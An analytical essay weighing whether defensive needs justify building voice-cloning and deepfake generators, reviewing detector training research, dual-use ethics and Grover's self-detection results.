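# Does defensive need justify building high-fidelity impersonation systems?

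## What is the argument for building impersonation systems for defence?

An impersonation system is software that produces speech, images or video meant to pass as a particular real person. Its most familiar product in fraud is the voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates one person's voice, usually from a short recording. Callers have used voice clones to pose as kidnapped relatives and as executives requesting money transfers. Companies that sell protection against these callers also make voice clones, as do academics who study the problem. Both tend to defend the practice by arguing that without convincing fakes, nobody could train software to detect fakes, test an organisation's staff or warn the public.

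Gaby Del Valle (2026) summarised the argument in a report for The Verge: "To fight deepfakes, you have to be able to make them." The headline was stronger: *The Only Way to Fight Deepfakes Is by Making Deepfakes*. A deepfake is media that deep learning has generated or altered. Del Valle was writing about startups such as Pindrop and Reality Defender, which sell detectors, models that score whether a recording, image or video is real or synthetic. Reality Defender cloned her voice for the story.

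These are different claims. A company can make deepfakes without building a generator, the kind of model that produces them, because it can download someone else's. "The only way" is a much stronger claim because it rules out every protection that involves no fakes, such as a bank hanging up and calling the customer back on a number it already has. Neither claim specifies quality. The disputed systems are high-fidelity, meaning their output is close enough to the real person that listeners or identity checks often accept it. The defensive-need argument is that defenders must build such systems to protect people from them. How much evidence that argument needs depends on how clones and detectors work.

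### How software clones a voice

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, described a three-part voice-cloning system from Google. One part, the speaker encoder, takes a few seconds of the target's speech, with no transcript, and returns 256 numbers that represent the voice. The team trained it on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 speakers so that clips of the same person gave similar numbers and clips of different people gave dissimilar ones. Speaker verification, the technology behind voice log-ins, involves the same task, so this part of the cloning system came out of security work.

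A synthesizer then takes the 256 numbers and the text the operator wants spoken, and predicts a mel spectrogram. This chart shows how much energy the speech has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 12.5 milliseconds, and so captures the pitch, timing and timbre of the voice. Finally, a vocoder turns the chart into a sound wave.

Listeners rated the results for similarity on a five-point scale. Two genuine clips of one person averaged 4.67, and clips of two different people of the same gender averaged 2.25. A clone of someone absent from the training data, compared with that person's real voice, scored 3.28, slightly closer to the score for two different people than to the score for one person. Jia and colleagues reported, as a point about safety, that their synthetic voices were easy to distinguish from real ones. Listeners cannot rely on hearing the difference with today's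 clones. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, 2025) described fake speech as often indistinguishable from real speech to the human ear.

Newer systems have changed the components more than the order of the steps. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) still starts with an encoder that turns a single untranscribed clip into a fixed-size vector. Other designs skip the spectrogram and predict speech as a string of discrete audio units, much as a language model predicts words. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways of cloning a new voice. Zero-shot cloning uses a short clip and leaves the model unchanged, while speaker adaptation fine-tunes the model by training it further on recordings of the target. The distinction affects what "building" means, because someone who clones a voice zero-shot produces a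 fake recording but no new model.

### How a detector learns to catch one

Detectors are trained on labelled examples. Alex Lisle, Reality Defender's chief technology officer, told Del Valle that the company takes "a bunch of real things" and a bunch of fake ones and tells the model which is which. The company has used Common Voice, an open collection of recordings, for the real speech, according to Mozilla Foundation's *How To Spot A Deepfake*. Reality Defender says it converts each clip into a spectrogram and feeds the image to a neural network, which looks for patterns across time and frequency and classifies the clip as real or fake. During training, the network is adjusted slightly after each wrong answer, over many thousands of clips.

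Huang and colleagues distinguish a controlled setting, in which developers synthesise fakes from real recordings with a generator they choose, from an "in-the-wild" one, in which they gather suspect audio from online platforms. Controlled generation gives labels known to be correct and as many samples as anyone wants. Collected audio is closer to what circulates, but its collectors usually do not know which generator made it. With either kind, the detector learns the traces of particular generators and often fails on generators whose output was not in its training data. Most of the pressure to build comes from this weakness, because a defender who waits for a new generator to appear in fraud will be late to detect it.

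Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its equal error rate, or EER. Suppose a detector scores 100 real recordings and 100 fakes from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a likelier fake. Any recording that scores above a chosen threshold counts as fake. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector wrongly flags 2 real recordings and misses 20 fakes. At 0.1, it misses only 1 fake but flags 25 real recordings. At 0.3, it flags 8 real recordings and misses 8 fakes. The two error rates are equal at that threshold, so the EER is 8%. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%.

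The tester in this example found the 0.3 threshold after seeing all the labels, but a bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in. At 0.5, the same detector would have classified 89% of the recordings correctly instead of 92%, and the gap can be much wider on unfamiliar fakes, so Huang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold alongside the EER. A low EER shows that a detector can separate real recordings from fake ones, but not whether its owner will choose the right threshold.

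### The four premises

A defender who wants to justify building a high-fidelity impersonation system has to establish all of the following:

1. The threat is real.
2. Protection requires a high-fidelity capability.
3. No substitute protects comparably.
4. With containment, the added protection exceeds the added risk.

There is plenty of evidence for the threat. Del Valle describes a fake Joe Biden who told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the 2024 primary, and a Zoom call in which someone used AI to pose as a Ukrainian official to the head of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A Pindrop executive told her of a customer that had hired the same person three times, with a different voice and face each time. The statistics are weaker evidence than these cases. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations*, reports a rise in talk about deepfakes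 for hire, which may not reflect the number of attacks. Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, but Biometric Update, a trade outlet, took the forecast from a blog post by the chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detectors. The documented cases are enough to show that the tools fraudsters already have are a threat, but a defender who proposes a generator better than any of those tools needs separate evidence that attackers will soon have one as good.

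The capability premise depends on what "high-fidelity" means. A fake that would fool a man's brother is harder to make than one that would fool his bank. Training a detector, testing a company's help desk and showing the public what a clone sounds like may need different levels of realism.

A substitute is a less dangerous way to get the same protection. Examples include ringing back on a known number and setting a challenge that a real person can meet easily but a generator cannot, like the CAPTCHA-like checks for video calls in NYU's *Real-time video Deepfake scams are here. This tool attempts to zap them*. Substitutes can stop working. Asking a caller to hold three fingers in front of the face used to expose a video fake, but Pindrop's Nicholas Holland told Del Valle that it "doesn't work at all now". The premise therefore needs checking against current attacks, and "comparably" leaves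 open how much protection a defender may give up for a safer method.

The last premise compares what the project adds to defence with the risk it adds, given containment, meaning limits on who can use the system and where its model files and recordings can go. The relevant risk is marginal risk, the harm beyond what existing tools already make possible. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) presents speech models that anyone can download, and the larger one preserves a speaker's voice better than any other open model in its tests and about as well as some closed commercial ones. A defender can fairly say that one more generator of that quality, kept in a locked laboratory, adds little danger. But the availability of a comparable model also weakens the claim that the defender needed to build one. A much better generator would avoid that objection, but the defender could then no longer claim that it adds little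 danger. It is therefore hard to hold both that the defender needs to build the system and that building it adds little danger, and much of the disagreement over particular projects is about which of these premises their builders are prepared to give up.

### Necessity, proportionality and dual use

The premises about substitutes and the balance of risk have a long history outside computing, and in the ethics of self-defence they appear as necessity and proportionality. Parry and Frowe (2021), in *Self-defense*, begin with a victim who can stop a murderous attacker only by throwing a grenade at him, and note that nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks he may. If he could have locked a door instead, throwing the grenade would fail the test of necessity, which requires the least harmful means that works. If the attacker had threatened only to pinch him, it would fail the test of proportionality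 even as the sole means, because it would do far more harm than it prevented. Public law has a similar structure. *Articulating the need to minimize moral incursions in research* quotes the European Union's rule that a measure must be suitable to its end, necessary to it, and not excessive in its burden on individuals.

The comparison with self-defence is too favourable to the builder in one respect. Force used in self-defence harms the attacker, who has made himself liable to it, but if a cloning system leaks or an employee misuses it, the harm falls on people who attacked nobody. Most accounts of self-defence make harm to bystanders much harder to justify than harm to the aggressor.

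Dual-use research is a closer parallel. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines a dual-use problem as one where knowledge could serve good or bad ends and the risk of bad use is high enough to put in doubt whether the researcher may go ahead. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, treat research for protection as an especially acute case, because a weapon-maker also needs to understand how a pathogen evades defences. One of their examples is Project Jefferson, a classified American programme that produced vaccine-resistant anthrax in 2001 to reproduce results that Russian researchers had already published. The threat in that case had at least some evidence behind it. By contrast, Miller and Selgelid argue that creating a microbe that exists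 only in a scientist's imagination is unnecessary and too risky. They also think the researcher should consider whether the new pathogen is a greater threat than the one the research is meant to guard against.

They are sceptical about relying on intentions, which outsiders can seldom verify, and look for physical signs instead. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans agents "of types and in quantities" that no peaceful purpose justifies. Quantity is a weak sign for software, which is easy to copy, but type is still useful. A system that can reproduce only the voices of five employees who agreed to a security test looks protective in a way that a system able to clone anyone's voice does not. Restricting the system this way also follows Miller and Selgelid's general advice on dilemmas, to look for a further option before trading one value off against another.

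The nearest official match for the four premises is a set of conditions the US government adopted in 2017 for funding experiments that make dangerous pathogens more dangerous. Evans (2018) lists them in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*. Among other things, the pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, the benefits must justify the risks, the laboratory must be able to contain what it makes, and no safer and equally effective method may exist "to address the same question". Evans objects to that last phrase because changing the method nearly always changes the question a little, so almost any risky experiment can meet the condition. He proposes comparing methods by the ends they serve, and cites an official benefit analysis that found the risky experiments uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research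 and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research.

His objection applies directly to impersonation. A company that asks whether its detector can catch the output of its own new generator can find out only by building the generator. If it asks instead how to keep a bank's customers safe from cloned callers, there are several possible answers, and some don't involve a generator. A builder who gets to frame the question narrowly therefore rules out the alternatives before anyone has examined them.

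Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, cautions against using such tests as a checklist. He treats proportionality and the minimising of risk as matters of degree, which suits impersonation systems because their quality and containment both vary. The stakes are also lower than in biology, since an escaped virus might kill millions, while a leaked cloning model would add to existing fraud and harassment. The tests still apply, but a cloning project could be acceptable at a level of risk that would rule out a virus experiment.

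### Five degrees of building

"Building" covers activities with very different risks, and arguments from defensive need often shift between them. The least risky is collecting fakes already in circulation, which creates no new fakes or models. A defender can also generate fakes with existing tools. Huang and colleagues ran real recordings through 16 generators to make training data, and Reality Defender similarly enlarged its supply of synthetic voices through a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning (Biometric Update, 2025). Defenders have many tools to choose from. *RVCBench* (2026) compares at least ten cloning models, whose scores for similarity to the target's voice on clean recordings range from 0.20 to 0.65.

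Adapting an existing generator goes further, because it produces a modified model that may imitate some people better than the original. Training a more capable generator creates an ability that may exist nowhere else, along with model files that someone could steal. Releasing or selling the system gives it to people its maker does not know, and the maker cannot recall the files once they are published.

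A good reason to collect fakes may not justify training a generator or selling one. Suppose a company's detector keeps missing fakes from a popular cloning service. The company then has a good reason to collect the service's output, or to generate more of it with an ordinary account. This doesn't justify training a better generator, because the new fakes might carry different traces from the ones the detector is missing. To justify the training, the company would have to show that its own generator resembles what attackers will use next. That would support keeping the generator in the laboratory and sharing the recordings, but it wouldn't be enough to justify selling the generator.

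DeepFaceLab is a tool for swapping one person's face onto another's in video, and its developers put the code online in 2018. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, defended the project with the proverb "The best defense is a good offense." Their main reasons were that detectors need high-quality fakes to train on and that the public needs to know what such fakes look like.

Both reasons are respectable, but neither requires giving everyone the tool. The developers could meet the need for training data by supplying swapped videos to detection researchers, and to some extent they did, since their output went into the dataset for a million-dollar detection contest that Facebook and Microsoft launched. They could inform the public by publishing clearly labelled examples. Open code does help detection by letting other laboratories make fakes with more varied faces and settings than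 one team would think of, but giving the code only to those laboratories would have secured most of that benefit. Petrov and colleagues also advertise that the software runs on a machine with two gigabytes of graphics memory and works almost like a point-and-shoot camera. This ease of use matters far more to a casual user than to a forensics laboratory, and the defensive case does little to explain it.

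## What kind of fakes does a detector need to learn from?

Petrov and colleagues defended DeepFaceLab partly by arguing that detectors need high-quality fakes to train on. Almost every detector learns from fakes of some kind, but this need justifies building a high-fidelity impersonation system only if the fakes have to be convincing and the defender cannot get them elsewhere. Experiments on training data give little support to either condition. They suggest that a detector needs fakes from many generators, that existing tools can make most of them, and that some useful training fakes impersonate nobody. The case for a steady supply of recent fakes is stronger.

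### Variety against volume

A team training a detector on 40,000 fake clips could make them all with one generator or make a few thousand with each of several. Huang and colleagues tested this choice with 16 generators and up to 40,000 fakes from each. They trained detectors on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the generators, using between 6.25% and 100% of the fakes from each. They ran every setting three times with generators picked at random, then averaged the results over ten test sets from outside the training data.

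The best overall result came from using all 16 generators with only 2,500 fakes from each, a total of 40,000 clips that one generator could have supplied alone. Adding more fakes from the same few generators soon stopped helping. The remaining error followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of generators cut it by roughly the same proportion. Going from one generator to two therefore helps much more than going from 15 to 16.

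"Overall" here combines two measures, the equal error rate (EER) and the share of mistakes at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Training on more generators strongly raised accuracy at the fixed threshold, but its effect on the EER was less consistent. The extra generators mainly taught the detector to put unfamiliar fakes on the correct side of 0.5, and did less to separate the scores of fakes from those of real speech. Adding more sources of real speech steadily lowered the EER but sometimes reduced accuracy. The accuracy gain from more generators is useful, but a bank with labelled recordings of recent calls might get part of it by moving its threshold, without any new generator.

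Only three of the 16 generators clone voices. Seven read text aloud in a fixed voice, and six are vocoders, which rebuild speech that someone has already spoken. Huang and colleagues took all these fakes from SpeechFake, an existing dataset. Their experiment is good evidence that a detector benefits from learning on varied fakes, but not that the fakes have to be convincing impersonations.

In *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*, Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing whole datasets. They took 1,000 fakes for each generation method in four public datasets, added 10,000 real clips, and trained a detector on the resulting 94 hours. They also trained the same kind of detector on each full dataset, then tested all five on three other collections.

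| Training set | Hours | Generation methods | Average EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 94 | 53 | 13.03% |
| SpeechFake (Chinese and English part) | 859 | 30 | 17.52% |
| SpoofCeleb | 1,982 | 10 | 19.67% |
| CD-ADD | 278 | 5 | 21.65% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 604 | 8 | 27.92% |

The mixed set did best with less than a twentieth of SpoofCeleb's hours. But the two sets differ in more than the number of methods. The mixed set drew on four datasets, so its fakes also had more varied speakers and recording conditions. All its real speech came from SpeechFake, while the SpoofCeleb detector learned from SpoofCeleb's own. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of real speech affects the EER. The count of 53 is also too high, because Yi and colleagues counted a method twice if it appeared in two datasets.

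Language may matter too. The mixed set beat SpoofCeleb by the widest margin on a collection of Chinese speech from social media, with an EER of 17.58% against 31.85%. The mixed set contains Chinese speech, while Huang and colleagues list SpoofCeleb as English. Without that collection, the mixed set would still have the lower average EER, but by much less, at about 10.8% against 13.6%. Having more methods did not always give better results, since CD-ADD, with five methods, did better than ASVspoof 5, with eight.

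In another, cleaner experiment, Yi and colleagues trained detectors on between 1% and 100% of a single dataset, keeping the generation methods the same. On unfamiliar test sets, detectors trained on SpeechFake mostly did best with 20% of the data, and those trained on ASVspoof 5 did best with 10% or 20%. Beyond that, more data from the same methods made them worse, perhaps because they learned the quirks of those methods too closely. This is direct evidence that a defender gains little by making more fakes with the same generator, however good it is.

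There is also some evidence against variety. *SPADE* (2026) concerns finding the synthetic part of a partial fake, such as a real voicemail in which a fraudster has changed the account number. When detectors learned from a single generator, three out of five did little better than guessing on fakes from the other generators. Training on four generators brought no extra gain on the fifth, unseen one. Pooling fakes from several generators may not be enough for this harder task.

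Park and Owens (2024) ran a much larger test with images. For *Community Forensics*, they collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, most of which they downloaded automatically from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In one experiment, they trained detectors on 100,000 images and varied the number of generators that produced them from 3 to 3,333. Performance rose with the number of generators but began to flatten after about 1,000. All of these generators used latent diffusion, which builds a compressed version of the image and then decodes it, yet the detectors also improved on images made by quite different methods.

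The kind of generator mattered as well as the number. A detector trained on 19 hand-picked generators with varied designs did about as well as one trained on 4,763 latent diffusion models, with fewer than half as many images. Combining the sets worked better than using either alone. Like Huang and colleagues, Park and Owens found that variety improved accuracy at a fixed threshold more than it improved the ranking of fakes above real images. They warn that the error rates are still too high for many critical uses. Most important for the argument about building, they got this variety by downloading thousands of generators, more than any defender could build.

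### How far existing generators can take a detector

Downloadable generators may be good enough for benchmarks but not for training a detector to catch the best commercial clones. Huang and colleagues tested this with a larger detector. Its training data included 9,717 hours of fakes. They made 590 of those hours with seven recent generators and took the rest from 17 public datasets. They then bought or requested 5,000 clips from each of nine commercial speech services, including those of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, and kept these clips out of the training data.

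The detector correctly classified 96.01% of the clips on average. Its weakest results were 86.30% on ElevenLabs and 87.32% on Qwen3, a service from Alibaba. These figures are impressive for services it had not trained on, but the test contained only fakes. A detector that called every recording fake would have scored 100%, so a bank can't use the result to estimate how many genuine customers the detector would flag.

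Huang and colleagues did use voice cloning. At least six of the seven generators they added can copy a voice from a short clip. They did not test the detector without fakes from these generators, so nobody knows how much of the 96% depends on them. A defender can reasonably cite the study to support making clones with existing models, but not to support training a new cloning model, because the team didn't train one.

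In *Teffic-Audio*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector without making any new fakes. They used 14 public datasets of fake and real speech and five more of real speech only. The detector's EER across 14 test sets was 1.454%, lower than those of commercial detectors from Modulate (1.586%), Resemble AI (2.099%) and Hiya (2.324%). This figure is flattering because the training data included the official training portions of some of those test sets. But their method is still informative, because they measured the effect of each change to the training.

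Simply merging the datasets of fakes gave an equal error rate (EER) of 7.159%. Giving each generator equal weight reduced it to 6.456%, and adding more real speech brought it to 5.435%. By far the largest improvement came from distorting the training clips with background noise, room echo, phone compression and lost packets, which cut the EER to 1.454%. The fakes were the same throughout. At least on these tests, a team with a disappointing detector had more to gain from distorting the recordings it already had than from making better ones.

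Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues compared convincing fakes with crude ones while holding everything else fixed, so realistic fakes may still have some special value for training. But there is good reason to doubt that realism matters most. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field, identifies unseen generation methods as the hardest problem for detectors, including methods that do not produce high-quality speech. A voice that sounds robotic to any listener can still get past a detector that was not trained on the traces its generator leaves. How realistic a fake sounds to people is therefore a different property from how hard it is to detect, and a generator can improve on one without changing the other.

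### Cheaper training material

Many fakes that are useful for training a detector are much less dangerous than a voice clone. One way to make them is to pass real speech through a vocoder. *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2023) uses this method as an alternative to building complete speech generators. The fakes in ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset, had taken more than ten organisations six months to create.

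The method starts with a genuine recording, reduces it to a spectrogram, and uses a vocoder to turn the spectrogram back into sound. The new clip has the same voice, words and timing as the original, but also contains traces left by the vocoder. The researcher labels it fake and trains the detector to tell it from the original. A fraudster would have little use for such a clip, since the speaker says only what they really said.

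Wang and Yamagishi made 10,320 of these clips from 2,580 real ones and compared them as training data with ASVspoof 2019's 22,800 conventional fakes. With the best training recipe for each, detectors trained on the vocoded clips had an EER of 11.27% across all the test sets combined, against 13.12% for those trained on the conventional fakes. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech by politicians and celebrities, the EER was 7.55% against 16.17%. Part of the advantage may come from pauses, which differed in length between the conventional fakes and real speech. A detector could learn that difference instead of the sound of synthetic speech. A vocoded copy has the same pauses as its original, so a detector can't use them to tell the two apart.

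On one test set from the ASVspoof 2021 contest, a detector trained on vocoded clips had an EER of 17.90%, against 3.63% for one trained on conventional fakes. Wang and Yamagishi thought that adding compressed audio to the training data might reduce the gap. Their detector also did worse on fakes from types of neural vocoder missing from its training data. Training on vocoded clips worked only for detectors that started from a model already trained on large amounts of real speech. Two older designs without such a model had some error rates close to 50%, about what guessing would give.

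Making vocoded speech also skips the early stages of speech generation. A complete system has to predict how a sentence should sound and may get its rhythm or emphasis wrong, whereas a vocoded clip keeps the rhythm and emphasis of a real person's recording. A training set made up only of vocoded speech therefore contains no examples of those mistakes for a detector to learn from.

Later work has kept using vocoded speech, alongside other training data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, trained detectors on 74,000 hours of audio, including about 18,000 hours that they treated as fake. Nearly half of the fake audio was vocoded real speech, and only about a third came from complete text-to-speech or voice-conversion systems. Their largest detector reached an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild, but 26% to 28% on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Vocoded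 speech can clearly make up much of the fake training data, though this mixture doesn't show how well it would work alone.

Some generators predict discrete audio units instead of a spectrogram. They use a neural codec, a model that compresses sound into these units and rebuilds it from them. Researchers have adapted the vocoder method by passing real speech through codecs instead of vocoders. *CodecFake+* (2025) describes a dataset made this way with 31 open-source codecs. It also collects fakes from the websites of codec-based generators, but uses them for testing because there were too few for training.

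Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, tested how much training on codec copies improves detectors. Compared with training on ASVspoof 2019, the best selection of copies cut an older detector's EER from 18.92% to 11.91% on fakes from 17 unseen generators, and from 32.06% to 27.07% on a harder collection from 40. They then tested a detector that Ge's team had already trained, which had an EER of 3.95% on the 17 generators and 22.19% on the 40. Further training on the copies reduced the first figure to 3.56% and left the second unchanged. A new training technique brought the figures to 3.00% and 21.80%.

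So codec copies are an easy way to improve a weak detector, but a strong one soon stops benefiting from them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 40-generator collection is difficult partly because its recordings are longer, so new generators may explain only some of the difficulty. Codec copies are also hard to label. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) points out that codecs also compress ordinary audio for storage and transmission, so a recording that has passed through one may count as either real or fake. A detector that learns to treat every codec trace as a sign of fraud could flag genuine callers.

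Self-blended images, which Shiohara and Yamasaki introduced in 2022, apply a similar idea to faces. Their method makes two slightly altered copies of one real photograph and blends the face from one copy into the other. This leaves a seam like a face swap's, but the picture still shows the same person. The detector learns to find the seam without training on real forgeries.

A 2025 benchmark by Pirogov and Artemev tested this detector on more recent face swaps. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports the results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Like the EER, AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold. The detector trained on self-blended images scored 0.857, the best of the six older detectors in the benchmark. When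 the testers shrank the images to 128 pixels, its score fell to 0.361, worse than guessing. Shrinking an image probably destroys the fine detail of the seam, and an entirely synthetic face may have no seam at all.

A detector can also be trained without fakes. Pianese and colleagues (2022) used speaker verification to compare a suspect recording with genuine recordings of the supposed speaker. Their system trains only on real speech, so it doesn't depend on any particular generator. Wang and Yamagishi list its equal error rate on the In-the-Wild dataset as 15.00%, about twice that of their own detector. The speaker-verification system also needs recordings of each person it protects, and it is likely to become less accurate as clones improve, because voice-cloning systems are built to reproduce the features that speaker verification measures.

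Real speech is more valuable as a foundation for training on fakes. Huang and colleagues built on a model that had learned from about 436,000 hours of unlabelled real speech before it saw any fakes. Lin and colleagues tried their training recipe on a small detector without this preparation, and its EER was 15.668%, compared with 1.454% for the detector that had it. The small detector also had far fewer parameters, so the preparation cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the two detectors learned from the same fakes and had very different error rates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defenders mainly lack better fakes.

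### The case for fresh fakes

New generators keep appearing, so a detector trained once will meet more and more fakes of kinds it has never seen. Miyachi and Uys cite a 2025 study by Richings and colleagues in which detectors trained on data from before 2023 did measurably worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025. Audio detectors show signs of the same problem. When Huang and colleagues tested the largest detector from Ge's team on the nine commercial services, it caught 99.20% of OpenAI's fakes but only 39.88% of Qwen3's.

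Huang and colleagues trained their own detectors on more recent fakes, and these detectors did better on Qwen3. The recent fakes may well explain some of the improvement over Ge's team, but Huang and colleagues also changed how they sampled the data. The size of the detector made a difference too, since their smaller one caught 55.94% and their larger one 87.32% after training on the same data.

BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, has tried to get a continuous supply of new fakes through an open competition, which Miyachi and Uys, who work there, describe. Some participants run image and video generators and earn more when their output fools the current detectors. Others earn rewards by submitting detectors that catch these fakes. New fakes enter the competition within hours, and BitMind develops its commercial detector from the winning entries. The rewards give participants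 a financial reason to try new generators as soon as they appear, so BitMind doesn't have to choose the generators itself.

To test whether this kept the detector current, Miyachi and Uys ran three successive versions on the same images. The fakes came from recent generators that were not represented in the training data of the oldest version, from November 2025. The AUC rose from 0.842 for that version to 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April version. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.904 and then to 0.936.

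This is the best evidence here for a steady supply of new fakes, and it is consistent with the variety experiments. But the later versions had trained on other output from the same families of generators, so their scores show how well the company caught up with known generators but not how well it would handle unknown ones. The later versions may also have had better designs, and Miyachi and Uys did not separate the effects of design and data by retraining one detector with and without the newest data. They also left audio out of the study, and they have a commercial interest in concluding that customers need a detector whose maker keeps updating it.

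Another of their tests suggests that ageing is a less urgent problem. They ran the April detectors on fakes that participants made more than two months later, in late June and early July. The image detector caught 92.3% and the video detector 80.0%, and neither figure changed much over the three weeks. The test included no real media, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and three weeks is too short to reveal a slow decline. Miyachi and Uys also don't give a comparable figure for when the detectors were first finished. Even so, a detector that still catches nine in ten new fake images after two months doesn't obviously need a new batch of fakes every few hours.

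Unlike ordinary data collection, the competition risks helping people evade detectors, because it pays them to find out what detectors miss and they can keep using what they learn. BitMind has published 50,399 images from the competition, made by 78 participants, some of whom did not disclose their methods. Publishing the images lets other laboratories train on them, and is much safer than publishing the methods. But a company that runs such a competition encourages evasion as well as detection, and should count that against it.

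### Which kinds of building this evidence supports

Collecting fakes that already circulate is easy to justify, but it may not yield enough training data. Teams can fill the gap by making more with existing tools, and there is strong evidence for doing so with voice clones as well as safer material, since a detector that was not trained on a popular cloning model's output is likely to miss some of it. Before making clones, though, a team should find out how much it can gain from public datasets, realistic distortion and vocoded speech, which carry less risk. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the gain can be large.

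The support for adapting a generator is narrower. When Wang and Yamagishi trained their vocoders further on the recordings they were about to process, the EER over all the test sets fell from 39.95% to 16.35%, before any of their other improvements. A vocoder rebuilds existing speech and cannot supply new words, so their result supports adjusting one to a bank's telephone recordings, but not fine-tuning a cloning model until it sounds exactly like the bank's chief executive.

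The evidence gives almost no support to training a more capable generator. Huang and colleagues already had fakes from well over a hundred generators, and the power law implies that one more of a familiar type would add very little. A generator of a new type could add more. BitMind's detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 image generators, but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which creates pixels directly instead of decoding a compressed image. Miyachi and Uys think their training data probably covered this type poorly. If attackers seemed likely to adopt a new type of generator before anyone had published one, a defender would have some reason to build an example for its unfamiliar traces. Nothing in these experiments shows that it would also have to produce convincing impersonations.

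This research largely depends on generators that other people published, which someone could cite in favour of open release. But Huang and colleagues also obtained 45,000 clips from nine commercial services without access to the underlying models, and Park and Owens used ready-made sample images when a generator's developers had not released a trained version. As with DeepFaceLab, a maker can help detection without releasing the tool.

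## Does making a generator help its maker detect it?

Even if defenders rarely need a better generator for its training data, a builder can argue that whoever makes a generator is best placed to detect its output. Resemble AI, which sells both voice clones and a detector, claims such an advantage. The best-known version of the argument comes from a team that built a generator of fake news text and concluded that it was also the best defence against its own output.

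### Grover against its own articles

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a language model that writes news articles in the style of a chosen publication. The user supplies details such as the website, date and headline, and Grover writes the body. It imitates publications rather than people, but its output was convincing. Human raters gave the original propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewrites 2.42.

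To make a detector, the team took a copy of Grover from an earlier point in its training and added an output that labels an article as human or machine. They then trained it further on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 written by Grover. For comparison, they also made detectors from GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, and BERT, a Google model designed to analyse text rather than write it. In the paper's headline result, Grover classified articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

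The detailed results below show the accuracy of each detector against Grover generators of three sizes, measured in parameters.

| Detector | Detector size | 1.5 billion | 355 million | 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
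| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |

The headline comparison overstates Grover's advantage, because its detector had more than four times as many parameters as any of the others. Against the largest generator, that detector scored 91.6% and the best alternative scored 70.1%, but a Grover detector the same size as the alternative scored 79.5%. More than half of the 21.5-point gap therefore came from size. At the smallest size, Grover led GPT-2 by only 3.6 points.

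A Grover detector was about 90% accurate against a generator of its own size, but less than 81% accurate against a larger one. Owning a generator would therefore help a defender much less if an attacker had a larger one.

Zellers and colleagues also tried to explain why Grover was good at detecting its own articles. Grover writes one word at a time, estimating the probability of each possible next word and choosing at random according to those probabilities. Unlikely choices accumulate, so long articles drift away from human writing. To limit this, Grover can exclude the least likely words, such as those that make up the last 4% of the probability. People do use such words, however. If a human writer's choices followed Grover's estimates exactly, the chance of avoiding that last 4% for 100 words in a row would be 0.96<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.7%. Articles that Grover writes with this cut-off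 always avoid it, and a detector that makes similar estimates can better identify where the cut-off falls.

If this explanation is right, a detector should work better when it resembles the generator, even if different teams built them. GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover but was not trained specifically on news. BERT had extra training on news, but it processes text in both directions instead of left to right. Zellers and colleagues did not test a left-to-right news model from another team, which might have done as well as Grover. Their detector also recognised articles from the largest GPT-2 model with 96% accuracy, although they had not built GPT-2.

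Later work was less encouraging. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) calls Grover the best defence against its own propaganda, but cites a finding by Adelani and colleagues that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews. Adelani's team had shown that GPT-2 could write such reviews, so sharing a model with the generator did not make the detector accurate. In *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023), Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues exposed further weaknesses in Grover by altering the articles they gave it.

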